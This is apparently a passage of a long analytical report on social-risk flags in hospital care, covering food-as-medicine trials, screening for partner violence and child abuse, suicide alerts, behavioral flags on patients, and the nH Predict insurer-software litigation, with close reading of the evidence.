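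FOOD-HF was too small to show whether providing food changes the number of heart failure readmissions and emergency visits. Its results were consistent with anything from half as many to more than twice as many. Patients who got food were more likely to report a meaningful improvement in quality of life, according to UT Southwestern's *Food-as-medicine trial shows promise for heart failure patients* (2026). However, patients knew whether they were getting food, which could have affected their answers. Those who got food rated the produce more highly than the prepared meals.

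The Navajo trial had much better results. Of the people who received meals, 12.3% were admitted to a hospital, compared with 26.0% of the control group. Participants had unusually few other ways to get food, since Navajo Nation has 13 grocery stores across 27,000 square miles. The team used traditional recipes and bought meat and produce from Native suppliers. It also gave household appliances to 16% of the meal group, including propane refrigerators for people without reliable electricity. A discharge planner who orders standard frozen meals for a patient in a city should not expect the same benefit.

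At $12 a meal, the 120 meals planned for each person cost $1,440, not counting delivery and appliances. About seven people would have to get meals to keep one of them out of the hospital, at a total food cost of roughly $10,000. That could compare well with the cost of an admission, but the estimate is uncertain because the meals could plausibly reduce the risk of admission by anywhere from 11% to 74%.

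None of these trials tested a food flag. The Kaiser trial chose patients by illness. More than half of the people in the other two trials were short of food, but neither trial required this. In Navajo Nation, the benefit was similar for people with and without enough food at home. The subgroups were small, but if that result holds up, a diagnosis of heart failure would be a better guide to who needs the meals than reporting hunger. The meals are low in salt, which helps control fluid, so they may work partly as a treatment for the heart.

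Their effect on food insecurity is less clear. Scores on a six-question survey improved by about half a point more in the Navajo meal group than in the control group, but the plausible range just included no difference. The abstract of the Kaiser trial and UT Southwestern's account of FOOD-HF give no results for food security.

Studies outside hospitals suggest that regular deliveries help people get enough food. HealthDay's *Food based support aids type 2 diabetes outcomes* describes a trial in which the odds of being food secure were about twice as high for people with diabetes who received groceries. In St. Louis, the NutriConnect trial is connecting hospital screening with food. According to its registry record, *Comparing the effectiveness of two produce prescription approaches*, it compares store credit with produce boxes and measures food security and diet. Because both groups get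 help with food, the trial can show which method works better but not how either compares with no help.

### The Task Force's verdict on food screening

In March 2025, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that assesses preventive care, found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for food insecurity. The panel's *Food Insecurity* (2025) applies to primary care, so it doesn't settle whether hospitals should ask inpatients about food as part of the five-need screen.

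The panel found only one acceptable trial of screening, in 789 families with young children. Parents who reported food shortages got information about local and federal assistance. Six months later, 29.6% of families in the screening group were food insecure, compared with 29.8% of the others. The trial is a fair test of handing out information, but it did not provide food.

The panel describes a small trial of home-delivered meals that had a better result. In random order, 44 people with diabetes spent 12 weeks with the meals and 12 weeks without them. While getting meals, 41.9% were food insecure, compared with 61.5% without them. Their blood pressure and blood sugar did not improve.

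Some commenters on the draft thought it might be unethical to run trials in which a control group gets no food. The Navajo researchers addressed this by offering the control group the same 60 days of meals after the trial. The panel stressed that its conclusion was not a recommendation against screening. It noted that poverty is the main cause of food insecurity and that a clinic can do little about a family's income. It found no studies of possible harms from screening, such as stigma or parents' fear that an honest answer could bring a visit from child protection services.

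### Waiting lists and eligibility rules

Patients who accept a referral may still have to wait. Researchers planning a national trial of home-delivered meals intended to recruit 2,300 older adults from the waiting lists of existing meal programs (*Evaluating effects of meal delivery on the ability of homebound older adults*). They expected at least that many to be waiting for meals.

Respite beds are scarcer. The Copenhagen center served ten hospitals with at most eight beds, enough for about 200 two-week stays a year. The United States has more than 150 respite programs, according to *Homelessness response*, but Eakin and colleagues report that over half a million Americans are homeless on any given day.

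Eligibility rules exclude some of the sickest patients. The Copenhagen center accepted only people who could climb a flight of stairs, look after themselves during the day and be alone at night. A similar rule elsewhere would exclude a homeless patient with a new hip or early dementia, who may stay in the hospital for weeks because nobody else will take them.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main federal food benefit, is also becoming harder to get. More than a third of people in the Navajo trial had used it in the previous year. A budget law passed in July 2025 extended SNAP's work requirements to more adults and ended exemptions for veterans and homeless people. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would cut federal spending on SNAP by about $187 billion over ten years. A social worker can still help a patient apply, but more of those applications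 will fail, and food banks will probably have to serve some of the people who lose benefits.

Delays in getting help matter most in the first days after discharge. Bring and colleagues cite a study of homeless patients in which about three-quarters of the readmissions within 30 days came in the first two weeks. A respite bed available on the day of discharge would cover those two weeks, but one that opens a month later would come too late to prevent any of the 30-day readmissions.

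## Safety flags: violence at home, child abuse and warnings about patients

A safety flag may mark a patient who is in danger, for example from a partner, a parent or suicidal thoughts, or one whom staff consider dangerous, usually because of a threat or an assault on an earlier visit. Hospitals call the second kind a behavioral flag. A nurse who learns that a patient's husband hits her should find a way to talk to her alone, while a nurse who learns that a patient once punched a colleague may want a security guard nearby. A mistaken safety flag, or a correct one that the wrong person reads, can do serious harm, whereas a mistaken food flag wastes a social worker's time.

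### Asking patients about partner violence

USPSTF's *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025) recommends that clinicians ask women of reproductive age about violence by a current or former partner. The panel was moderately certain that this screening has a moderate benefit if women who screen positive get lasting help. Three months earlier, it had found too little evidence to judge screening for food insecurity.

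The trials that tested screening directly do not support the recommendation. Three randomized trials compared screening with no screening in 3,759 women, and women who screened positive got brief education and information about services. The trials followed women for 3 to 18 months, according to HealthDay's *Screen Women of Reproductive Age for Intimate Partner Violence* (2025). Screened women suffered as much violence as the others, and their mental health and quality of life were no better.

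The case for screening relies instead on trials of longer-term help for pregnant women and new mothers. One trial of women with various risks to their pregnancies included 306 who had reported violence. Some of these 306 got counseling for all their risks, including smoking and depression, in about five sessions over five months. Their odds of further violence were about half those of the control group (plausible range 20% to 71% lower), and they had two very premature babies, compared with nine in the control group. Two trials of home visits over one to two years also found less violence, but chance could explain the difference in one.

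The panel therefore had to assume that screening would lead women to help of this kind, and that the help would also work for women who were not pregnant. Both assumptions are plausible, but giving a patient a hotline number as she leaves the hospital is much closer to the brief help that failed. Screening on a ward is more likely to help patients who screen positive if a counselor can stay in touch with them for months.

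Screening tools also vary widely in accuracy, catching between 26% and 87% of abused women in studies of violence over the past year. USPSTF illustrates the results with HARK, a four-question screen that catches 80% of cases and correctly clears 95% of other women. If 15,000 of 100,000 women had suffered violence, HARK would identify 12,000 of them and wrongly flag 4,250 others, so about 74% of flagged women would have been abused. USPSTF's published statement gives 83% and lists 81,000 "true-positive" results, more than five times the number of abused women in the example. The 81,000 appears to be the number of women HARK would correctly clear.

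There is very little evidence on men. In one emergency department study of 53 men, the HITS questions, which CMS uses in its five-need screen, identified 46% of those who had suffered physical abuse and 30% of those who had suffered psychological abuse.

Many people hide violence because they fear the consequences of telling a clinician. Some US states require clinicians to report abuse to the authorities, and a patient may worry about the police or about losing her children. Two trials looked for harm from asking about violence and found none, though one checked for harm to women only immediately after screening. Clinicians should ask in private, which on a ward may mean finding a pretext to send a visitor out of the room.

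### Abuse of older adults

More than one in ten Americans aged 60 or over report abuse or neglect in the past year, and a hospital may send such a patient home with the person responsible. The US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening older or vulnerable adults for abuse by a caregiver. It found no studies of whether screening helps or harms them.

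The panel found only two studies of how accurately screening tools detect abuse in older people. A questionnaire for dental patients identified 46% of those who had suffered physical or verbal abuse. A tool for emergency departments identified 94%, with a plausible range from 71% to 100%, so a hospital has some reason to prefer it. The panel lists retaliation and abandonment by the abuser among the possible harms of screening. Abandonment matters especially at discharge, because a patient who can't wash or cook without her son may lose her only help if she reports him. Staff need to arrange another caregiver or a nursing facility before they confront the family.

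### Predicting partner violence from records and scans

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried to identify abused patients without relying on them to disclose the abuse. In *Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence*, Gu, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from 841 women who had enrolled in a hospital's domestic abuse program and 5,212 women of similar age and background with no recorded abuse.

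One model used structured data such as diagnoses, medicines, emergency visits, and the body part and time of each scan. Another used the text of clinical notes and radiology reports, which a language model had converted into lists of numbers. The combined model used both and made a new estimate each day a patient had contact with the hospital. Its area under the curve was 0.88. The figure was 0.82 at a second hospital in the same network, and 0.84 among women with a diagnosis of abuse who had never enrolled in the program.

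Mental illness, painkillers and many scans of the arms raised the estimated risk in the structured model, while regular mammograms lowered it. Bharti Khurana, the radiologist who leads the project, explains in Mass General Brigham's *AI & Preventing Domestic Violence* that scans are important because a person who raises an arm to protect her face may break the forearm bone on the little-finger side, whereas someone who tries to catch herself in a fall tends to break the one on the thumb side.

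NIH's *Researchers develop AI tool to predict patients at risk* (2026) describes the combined model as accurate "88% of the time", but that figure is the area under the curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients, not how often it is right. At the team's chosen cut-off, sensitivity and specificity (the share of women not being abused whom the model correctly clears) were both just above 73%. At those rates, if 5% of a hospital's female patients were being abused, about one in eight flagged women would be a victim of abuse. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true share of patients being abused, and they recommend testing the model on ordinary patients before any clinical use.

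The model reportedly flagged 80.6% of women in a later group before they sought help, on average 3.7 years before. But the researchers counted from the first flag, so a woman with many hospital visits had many chances to be flagged. If a woman who was not abused had ten visits, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, she would have a 65% chance of at least one. The real figure would be lower because the model's estimates for the same patient tend to be similar, but to judge the published lead times, readers need to know how many of the controls were flagged at least once.

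The records also don't show when the violence began. The median lead was 4.6 years, and the longest possible was under seven, because the records started in 2017 and the later group enrolled in 2023. The model must therefore have flagged many women near the start of their records. It may have detected violence that was already happening, or picked up on long-standing characteristics, such as depression or a poor neighborhood, that make later violence more likely. A doctor would need to approach a woman who might be at risk in the future differently from one who was hit last week.

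It is unclear how widely the tool is used in patient care. CBS News' *Boston doctor builds tool to identify patients at risk* reported that the hospital was introducing a version in its emergency department and some primary care sites. But in March 2026 NIH said the team still planned to develop a tool inside the electronic record, and Khurana called the research a "proof of concept" in Mass General Brigham's *AI Tools for Early Detection of Intimate Partner Violence*. No published study has measured what happened to patients after a clinician saw a score.

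Khurana's team wants clinicians to use the score to start a conversation, not to make a diagnosis or force a disclosure. Clinicians can offer every patient general information about abuse, including those who deny being abused. This is a sensible use of an unreliable score, because most of the women it flags would lose little from such a conversation. But clinicians could offer everyone the same information without a score, so a trial would have to show that the score adds something.

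### How child abuse alerts work

Emergency departments have used automated child abuse alerts for longer. These are meant to catch injuries that look minor but signal worse to come, such as a bruise on a baby too young to crawl. Peterson, Yealy and colleagues (2024) report in *Barriers to Adoption of a Child-Abuse Clinical Decision Support System* that 20% to 25% of children diagnosed with physical abuse had already seen a clinician who missed it.

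Doctors at the University of Pittsburgh's medical center developed the best-known system. Its first version had 30 age-based triggers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *EMR alert may help physicians screen children for physical abuse*. The software flagged 226 children under two in about six months, without showing doctors the results. According to the review *Identifying children exposed to maltreatment*, the accuracy study had a serious flaw because, apart from the children already known to be abused, the researchers checked only a small, non-random sample. They could therefore have missed other abused children whom the triggers failed to catch.

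Later versions combine several kinds of trigger. A nurse answers short screening questions about the child, such as whether the family delayed seeking care and whether their account fits the injury. The software also checks the reason for the visit, the tests a doctor orders and the diagnosis. *Integration of physical abuse clinical decision support at 2 general emergency departments* (2019) describes a version that also searched the text of notes. If a child meets any of the criteria, the doctor gets an alert and a link to an order set, a ready-made list of the X-rays, blood tests and consultations that pediatric guidelines recommend.

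The triggers act at different stages of a doctor's thinking. A nurse's answer can lead a doctor to suspect abuse. A doctor who orders X-rays of a baby's whole skeleton already suspects it, so the alert can only prompt the remaining tests.

### What the alerts changed

*Disseminating child abuse clinical decision support among commercial electronic health records* (Feldstein, Barata and colleagues, 2023) describes how the University of Wisconsin and Northwell Health in New York adapted the Pittsburgh system. The table compares their results with two Pittsburgh studies, including *Implementation of routine electronic health record-based child abuse screening* (2018), which covered 13 emergency departments.

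| Hospitals | Alerts or positive screens | Reports to child protection | Evaluations in line with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 13 departments | 1.9% of screened children | More among screened children than others | Not measured |
| Pittsburgh, 2 general departments | 156 children under two | Not measured | 7 of 10 before, 22 of 44 after |
| Wisconsin | 3.5% of children under ten | 0.6% of children before, 0.9% after | 80% before, 75% after |
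| Northwell | 1.7% of children under 13 | 0.3% after, no earlier figure | 33% before, 50% after |

Alerts helped staff notice more suspicious injuries. At the two general departments in Pittsburgh, the number of young children identified with such injuries rose from 10 to 44. The number whom doctors evaluated properly rose from 7 to 22, although the share appeared to fall. The researchers suggest that many of the extra injuries were less serious ones that doctors would previously have missed.

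In the 13-department study, nurses screened 68% of 17,163 eligible children. More reports among screened children could mean that screening uncovered abuse, but nurses may also have been more likely to screen children who already worried them. The Wisconsin comparison is better because it covers all children before and after the change. The increase there was about 33 extra reports in a year.

Better testing was harder to achieve. Duke Center for Child and Family Policy (2023) reviewed four studies of the Pittsburgh system and its variants and found that the systems did not increase compliance with guidelines, which was already 70% to 80%. Compliance at Northwell started much lower. Feldstein and colleagues report that chance could explain its improvement (p = 0.09), although a standard test on the published counts gives a p value of about 0.01. Doctors at Northwell used the order set only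 23 times, and 22 of those evaluations followed the guidelines. If those 23 children are among the 111 in the comparison, only 38% of the others had a proper evaluation, hardly more than before. The order set may have helped, or the doctors who opened it might have ordered the right tests anyway.

Among doctors who answered a survey, 81% in Wisconsin wanted to keep the system, compared with 3% at Northwell. Northwell's record software could not show the alert until the doctor began to write a note, often after examining the child. One doctor asked for it to appear earlier, while there was still time to look for other signs of abuse.

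Even in Pittsburgh, many clinicians knew little about the alert system. Peterson and colleagues surveyed 71 emergency clinicians about four years after most of their departments had adopted it. Thirty-eight percent could not recall seeing an alert, and 69% did not know what its lightbulb icon meant. The 19 departments had 196 clinicians and about 30,000 child visits a year. If 1.9% of those visits produced a positive screen, each clinician would see about three a year, too few to keep the icon familiar. Alerts can also fail for technical reasons. *What We Can Learn From Failure* (2020) describes another child-protection alert that appeared in only 45 of the 323 cases where it should have.

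### Missed abuse and wrongly investigated families

None of these studies measured whether children were safer afterwards. A report to child protection may lead to a child's rescue, but it may also put an innocent family through weeks of fear. Wisconsin's figures don't show how many of the extra reports led to a finding of abuse.

False alarms are inevitable because abuse is rare among the children who come to an emergency department. The review *Diagnostic Tools in the Detection of Physical Child Abuse* describes a checklist study of 4,290 young children in which only three of every 100 suspected cases turned out to be abuse. Doctors may also be too suspicious without software. More than a third of the Pittsburgh clinicians wrongly thought a newborn with a harmless eye hemorrhage, clearly recorded at birth, needed an abuse evaluation.

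An alert does not have to lead to an accusation. In Wisconsin, doctors reported 17% of the children who triggered one. For the other 83%, an alert might mean a second look at an injury, or a set of X-rays and a frightening conversation. Before the alerts began, doctors at both hospitals said they would accept about 50 whole-skeleton X-ray examinations to find one child with a hidden fracture. That seems reasonable when the alternative is to send a baby home to someone who may cause a fatal injury. The same ratio would be a poor standard for reports to child protection, because a report can harm an innocent family more than an X-ray can.

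Mistakes affect some families more than others. *Developing and Testing the Usability of a Novel Child Abuse Clinical Decision* cites research in which doctors evaluated minority children for abusive head injury more often than white children, and reported publicly insured children more often than privately insured ones. A fixed set of triggers could reduce that bias by making doctors consider abuse for the same injuries in every family. At Wisconsin and Northwell, children of different races were equally likely to trigger an alert, but publicly insured children triggered more alerts. Poor children may suffer more of the injuries on the list, or nurses may answer the screening questions differently for their parents. The hospitals would need to compare children with the same injury to find out.

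### Pop-up and passive alerts about suicide

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that tested whether it matters how an alert appears. Software used diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic data to estimate each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. The trial took place in outpatient neurology clinics, which saw some patients at raised risk, such as those with Huntington's disease, but did not routinely ask everyone about suicide.

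The software flagged the 596 of 7,732 visits where the estimated risk was at least 2%. It then randomly assigned each flagged visit to show the clinician either an interrupting pop-up plus a notice in a side panel, or only the side-panel notice.

Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of those with only the passive notice. They recorded an assessment in 22% and 4%. In the same clinics a year earlier, the figure was 8% for comparable patients. The passive notice was therefore no better than no alert, which is a warning for hospitals that display social-risk flags as an icon or banner. Even with the pop-up, clinicians recorded no assessment in more than three-quarters of visits.

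The trial measured assessments rather than deaths, and was far too small to detect a change in suicide attempts. The records show no attempts in either group within 30 days, but the model's average risk estimate of about 3.4% implies roughly 19 among the 561 patients. Assessments can't explain the difference, since half of those attempts should have been in the passive group, where clinicians assessed almost nobody. Some patients may have been treated elsewhere after an attempt, but the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics by a wide margin.

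A hospital that added pop-ups for suicide, child abuse, violence and food would soon lose the benefit of each. One of the Pittsburgh clinicians complained of "pop-up fatigue". *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* notes that the extra work from alerts depends on the risk cut-off, how the software handles repeated alerts, and how many flagged patients clinicians already know are at risk. It also says the benefit of the help that follows an alert is uncertain. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a larger test of a suicide-risk model among behavioral health patients in three health systems.

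### Flags that warn staff about patients

Hospitals have a strong reason to warn staff about violence. About three-quarters of emergency nurses and a quarter of emergency physicians have been physically assaulted during their careers, according to *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* by Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues (2023). A nurse who knows that a patient attacked someone last month can keep the door open and ask a colleague to stay close.

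It is unknown whether flags prevent assaults. Most nurses in *Qualitative Perspectives of Emergency Nurses on Electronic Health Record Behavioral Flags* found them unhelpful. More than half said a flag made them more cautious but would not stop a patient from becoming violent. Nearly all thought repeated flags had "no teeth", because federal law requires emergency departments to treat everyone who comes.

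Staff usually place these flags. At Penn, any nurse, technician or physician could do so. Agarwal and colleagues examined visits by 195,601 Black and white patients to three Penn emergency departments from 2017 to 2019. Only 683 patients had a flag, at a rate of 4.0 per 1,000 among Black patients and 2.4 per 1,000 among white patients. After adjusting for age, sex, time of arrival and other factors, they found that the rate for Black patients was about 2.5 times the rate for white patients.

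The records did not show what each patient had done, so the study can't separate biased decisions from differences in behavior or in the conditions that provoke it, such as long waits. Research on children offers better evidence of bias. *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* found that staff in a pediatric emergency department were more likely to mark Black youths as a high aggression risk than white youths with similar scores on a formal assessment. Edwell, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 55,865 hospital encounters in *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* and found higher rates of flags for Black children, particularly those under eight. They suggest that staff may have been reacting to the families, since a small child is rarely a physical threat.

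At Penn, flagged patients had fewer tests and medicines than other patients. They were also more likely to leave before a clinician saw them or against medical advice, which happened in about 15% of their visits. Patients who leave this way usually get no discharge plan, so a safety flag that made it more likely could cancel the benefit of any flag for food or housing. Flagged patients also came with less urgent problems (10% of their visits were in the lowest triage category, compared with 3% for others), which could explain some of the difference in testing. The paper is inconsistent about whether flagged patients were more or less likely to go home through an ordinary discharge.

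Among flagged patients, Black patients spent a median of 28 minutes in the waiting room, compared with 18 for white patients. Black patients were also less likely to get a scan such as a CT or an ultrasound (13% of visits, compared with 22%). Triage staff had rated Black patients' problems as less urgent on average, which may explain part of the gap, unless the ratings were also biased. The study did not compare waits for Black and white patients without flags, so the gap may have existed before anyone placed a flag. Agarwal and colleagues consider the differences in care small and think hospitals should first address how staff place flags.

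They propose that a team review each incident and authorize the flag, that staff consider removing it after visits without trouble, and that it expire after a set time, such as a year. Expiry matters because a single incident could affect a patient's care many times. At Penn, the 683 flags were present at 6,851 visits, about ten for each patient. A hospital could make an exception for a serious assault, but someone should have to renew the flag and give a reason.

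Warnings based on software that predicts violence would still need review, partly because a patient could receive one without having threatened anyone. In *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019) trained models on clinical notes from two Dutch psychiatric institutions. The area under the curve was 0.80 at one and 0.76 at the other, but each model did significantly worse on the other institution's patients.

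### When an abuser can read the record

Patients can now read much of their record online, and so can anyone who has their password or can force them to log in. If a nurse records that a patient's husband beats her, he may read it that evening. A family doctor quoted in *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care* recalled a case in which a partner opened a patient's record and found domestic violence on her problem list. Such cases may be uncommon. English primary care staff in *Primary care staff's views and experience of patients' online access* feared coerced access and mistakes in hiding sensitive entries, but described possible risks more than cases they had seen. Victims also have good reason not to tell their doctor when a partner has read their record, so staff may not hear about some cases.

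An abuser may have official access to the patient's record. Parents often manage a child's account, so a parent whom a doctor suspects of abuse may be the first to read the doctor's note about it. *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access* examines a US law that limits when providers may withhold electronic records. It cites an estimate that guardians may be using as many as 76% of adolescents' own accounts. An older patient may depend on a relative to handle appointments and prescriptions online. *Experiences of Older Mental Health Patients and Their Care Partners* recommends letting patients choose which parts of the record a helper can see, to keep helpers from using the account to control them.

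Leaving the violence out of the record would protect the patient from this danger, but the next doctor would not know about the violence. Clinicians disagree about whether to record it. In *Juggling confidentiality and safety*, one family doctor would respect a woman's wish to keep abuse out of her notes unless children were affected. Another would record it anyway and accept that the perpetrator might see the entry.

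Hiding the flag from the online account while keeping it visible to staff avoids most of this conflict. CBS News reports that the Boston team does this with its partner-violence alerts and offers patients a QR code instead of a leaflet that an abuser might find. But hiding the flag is not enough if the same information appears in a visit note, a diagnosis list or the printed discharge instructions. A partner sitting beside the screen can also see a pop-up. Before discharge, a nurse should ask the patient in private who else can open her account and which phone number is safe to call.

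## The nH Predict score and disputes over when care ends

Hospitals add most social-risk flags to get patients more help, but a forecast of how long a patient will need care can influence when an insurer stops paying for it. The best-known example is nH Predict, software from naviHealth, which manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage plans. Private insurers run these plans, which cover more than half of people on Medicare, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

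The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount per person, so the insurer gains when patients use cheaper care. In 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, and 30 days of home health visits cost about $1,907, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020 and later renamed it Home & Community Care.

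### What the software estimates

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, lists nH Predict's estimates, which include the length of a patient's stay in a nursing facility, the amount of therapy, the likely improvement in function, the chance of a return to the hospital, and the help the patient will need from a caregiver afterwards. The software also estimates where the patient will go next, based on where similar patients went.

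The forecasts are based on the experience of earlier patients, but outsiders can't check how the software identifies similar patients. A federal court has excused the company from handing over the software's data, rules and source code.

Even an accurate forecast is a poor guide to when a particular patient should leave. If 17 days is the median stay for similar patients, half of them stayed longer. Past stays also depended partly on what insurers agreed to pay for, so if insurers ended coverage too early, software trained on those stays would predict stays that are too short.

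### From a forecast to a review date

naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, and about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. Coordinators can approve coverage but can't deny it. While a patient is in a nursing facility, the coordinator uses nH Predict to help choose when to check whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. At each check, the coordinator either approves more days or passes the case to a medical director, who can end coverage. UnitedHealth Group says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on the software.

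If that account is right, the score could affect coverage without deciding it. Suppose two patients are recovering at the same speed, but the software predicts 14 days for one and 24 for the other. If coordinators schedule their reviews for those dates, the first patient faces a possible denial ten days sooner. The company says coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the dates. This effect would be weaker if they often depart from the forecast, but there seem to be no published figures on how often they do.

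The Senate investigators found one case in which the timing of a denial closely matched the forecast. The software projected 16.6 days of care for a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, and the patient's attorney said that naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day. One case proves little, because a good forecast will sometimes match the right discharge date. The patient's insurer was probably not UnitedHealthcare, because naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare only in July 2019.

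The software may also have influenced where patients went after leaving the hospital. A January 2022 presentation described a care coordinator completing nH Predict during the hospital stay "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions to facilities. The company's 2026 filing said that coordinators had not used nH Predict in any part of these advance reviews since May 2023, which suggests that some did before then.

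### The Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023, the families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, could involve thousands of people in 21 states (Payerchin, 2023, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). The plaintiffs, who now include other members, allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny necessary care. They also allege that the insurer knew the model "has a 90% error rate" (Mealey's, 2026, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*).

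The companies deny this. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits only some facts about Gene Lokken's care. He entered a hospital in May 2022, his records mention a fractured leg and ankle, and he had physical therapy in early July. His plan then denied coverage and, despite appeals on his behalf, did not pay for the services he received afterward.

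In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the case, ruling that the federal Medicare Act overrides the state-law claims of bad faith, unjust enrichment and unfair business practices, among others (law firm AGG, *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*). He let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and a court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding who deserved more care.

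None of the plaintiffs had finished Medicare's appeals process, which the law normally requires before a lawsuit. Snowbeck reports in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* that Tunheim waived the requirement because the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would be futile. That ruling allowed the case to proceed but did not settle whether any denial was wrong.

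The remaining claims are so narrow that a verdict may not settle the wider argument about the software. If a physician signed every denial but routinely followed the forecast, the plaintiffs might lose even though the software had influenced the decisions. A verdict in their favor would not show that the forecasts were inaccurate.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to give the plaintiffs documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The company must also hand over records on how it evaluated and paid care coordinators. Those records could matter more than the source code, since the Senate report cites news stories that UnitedHealthcare set performance goals tying reviewers closely to the algorithm's recommendations. The judge deferred the question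 of whether nH Predict determines coverage.

On September 1, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the company to add a "filed-rate" defense to its answer, although the plaintiffs had objected that the request came more than a year late. This defense generally bars lawsuits that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The court also gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. As of September 4, it had not certified the case as a class action. No later ruling seems to have appeared by December, so the central allegation remains unproven.

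### What the Senate figures measure

The Senate report, by the subcommittee's majority staff, contains figures on prior authorization for post-acute care that insurers do not normally publish. Prior authorization means that an insurer must approve care before the patient receives it. The table gives the share of requests that UnitedHealthcare initially denied.

| Type of care | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
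| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

The overall denial rate barely changed because post-acute care makes up a small share of all requests. In 2022 CVS, another large insurer, also denied requests for post-acute care about three times as often as requests in general, and Humana, a third, denied them more than 16 times as often.

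The rise at UnitedHealthcare was large, but these figures can't show that nH Predict caused it. They cover requests to enter a facility, while the named plaintiffs' cases concern decisions to stop paying during a stay. Most of the increase also came well after UnitedHealthcare started using nH Predict in July 2019. Its denial rate for post-acute care had reached only 10.9% in 2020, and most of the rise came in 2021 and 2022, when the company was moving more of this work to naviHealth and introducing other software.

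One of those other tools offers better evidence of how software can affect denials. The model sorted requests for automatic approval or human review, and in early tests, reviews became faster and denials increased. People still made the denials. According to the meeting minutes, the increase came from evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. That may be true, but the tests undermine the argument that a tool can't increase denials if only people can issue them.

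Insurers can also deny a lot of care without nH Predict. naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, although nH Predict isn't used for either, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after company training sessions that emphasized their high cost.

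A denial also doesn't always harm the patient. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites studies, mostly with data from 2018 or earlier, in which Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than others but did as well or better, including on returns to the hospital. None of the published denial figures include what happened to patients afterwards.

### Why reversed appeals don't give the error rate

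The federal health department's inspector general reviewed 19 Medicare Advantage insurers' decisions from June 2024. According to its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. They reversed 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued.

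The 95% reversal rate covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. Out of 1,000 denials, patients would appeal 180, and the insurers would reverse 171. The other 820 would not be reviewed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of wrong denials would be 17% if all 820 were right and 99% if all 820 were wrong.

An earlier inspector general audit, described in the Senate report, took a better approach by sampling denials from 2019 whether or not anyone had appealed. Reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. The audit covered many kinds of care, so this rate may not apply to nursing facilities. If it did, about 107 of the 820 denials in the example would be wrong, and the total error rate would be about 28%.

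Even the 17% could be too high, because insurers sometimes reverse a denial that was reasonable at the time. An appeal may include medical records that the first reviewer never saw. KFF notes that insurers may also reverse denials early because unresolved cases go to an independent reviewer, whose disagreement would hurt the plan's quality rating. But patients who don't appeal may have good cases and be too sick or confused to pursue them.

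The plaintiffs' 90% figure has the same problem if it comes from reversed appeals. It also wouldn't measure nH Predict's accuracy. The software predicts a number of days, so a fair test would compare its forecasts with the time patients actually needed.

A successful appeal still takes time. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. Many of these patients presumably wait in the hospital, and many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge for hospital stays.

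### What Medicare allows

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have been allowed to refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. They can apply their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. Medicare's criteria for covering a nursing facility stay include a need for daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that only such a facility can practically provide, but not a predicted length of stay.

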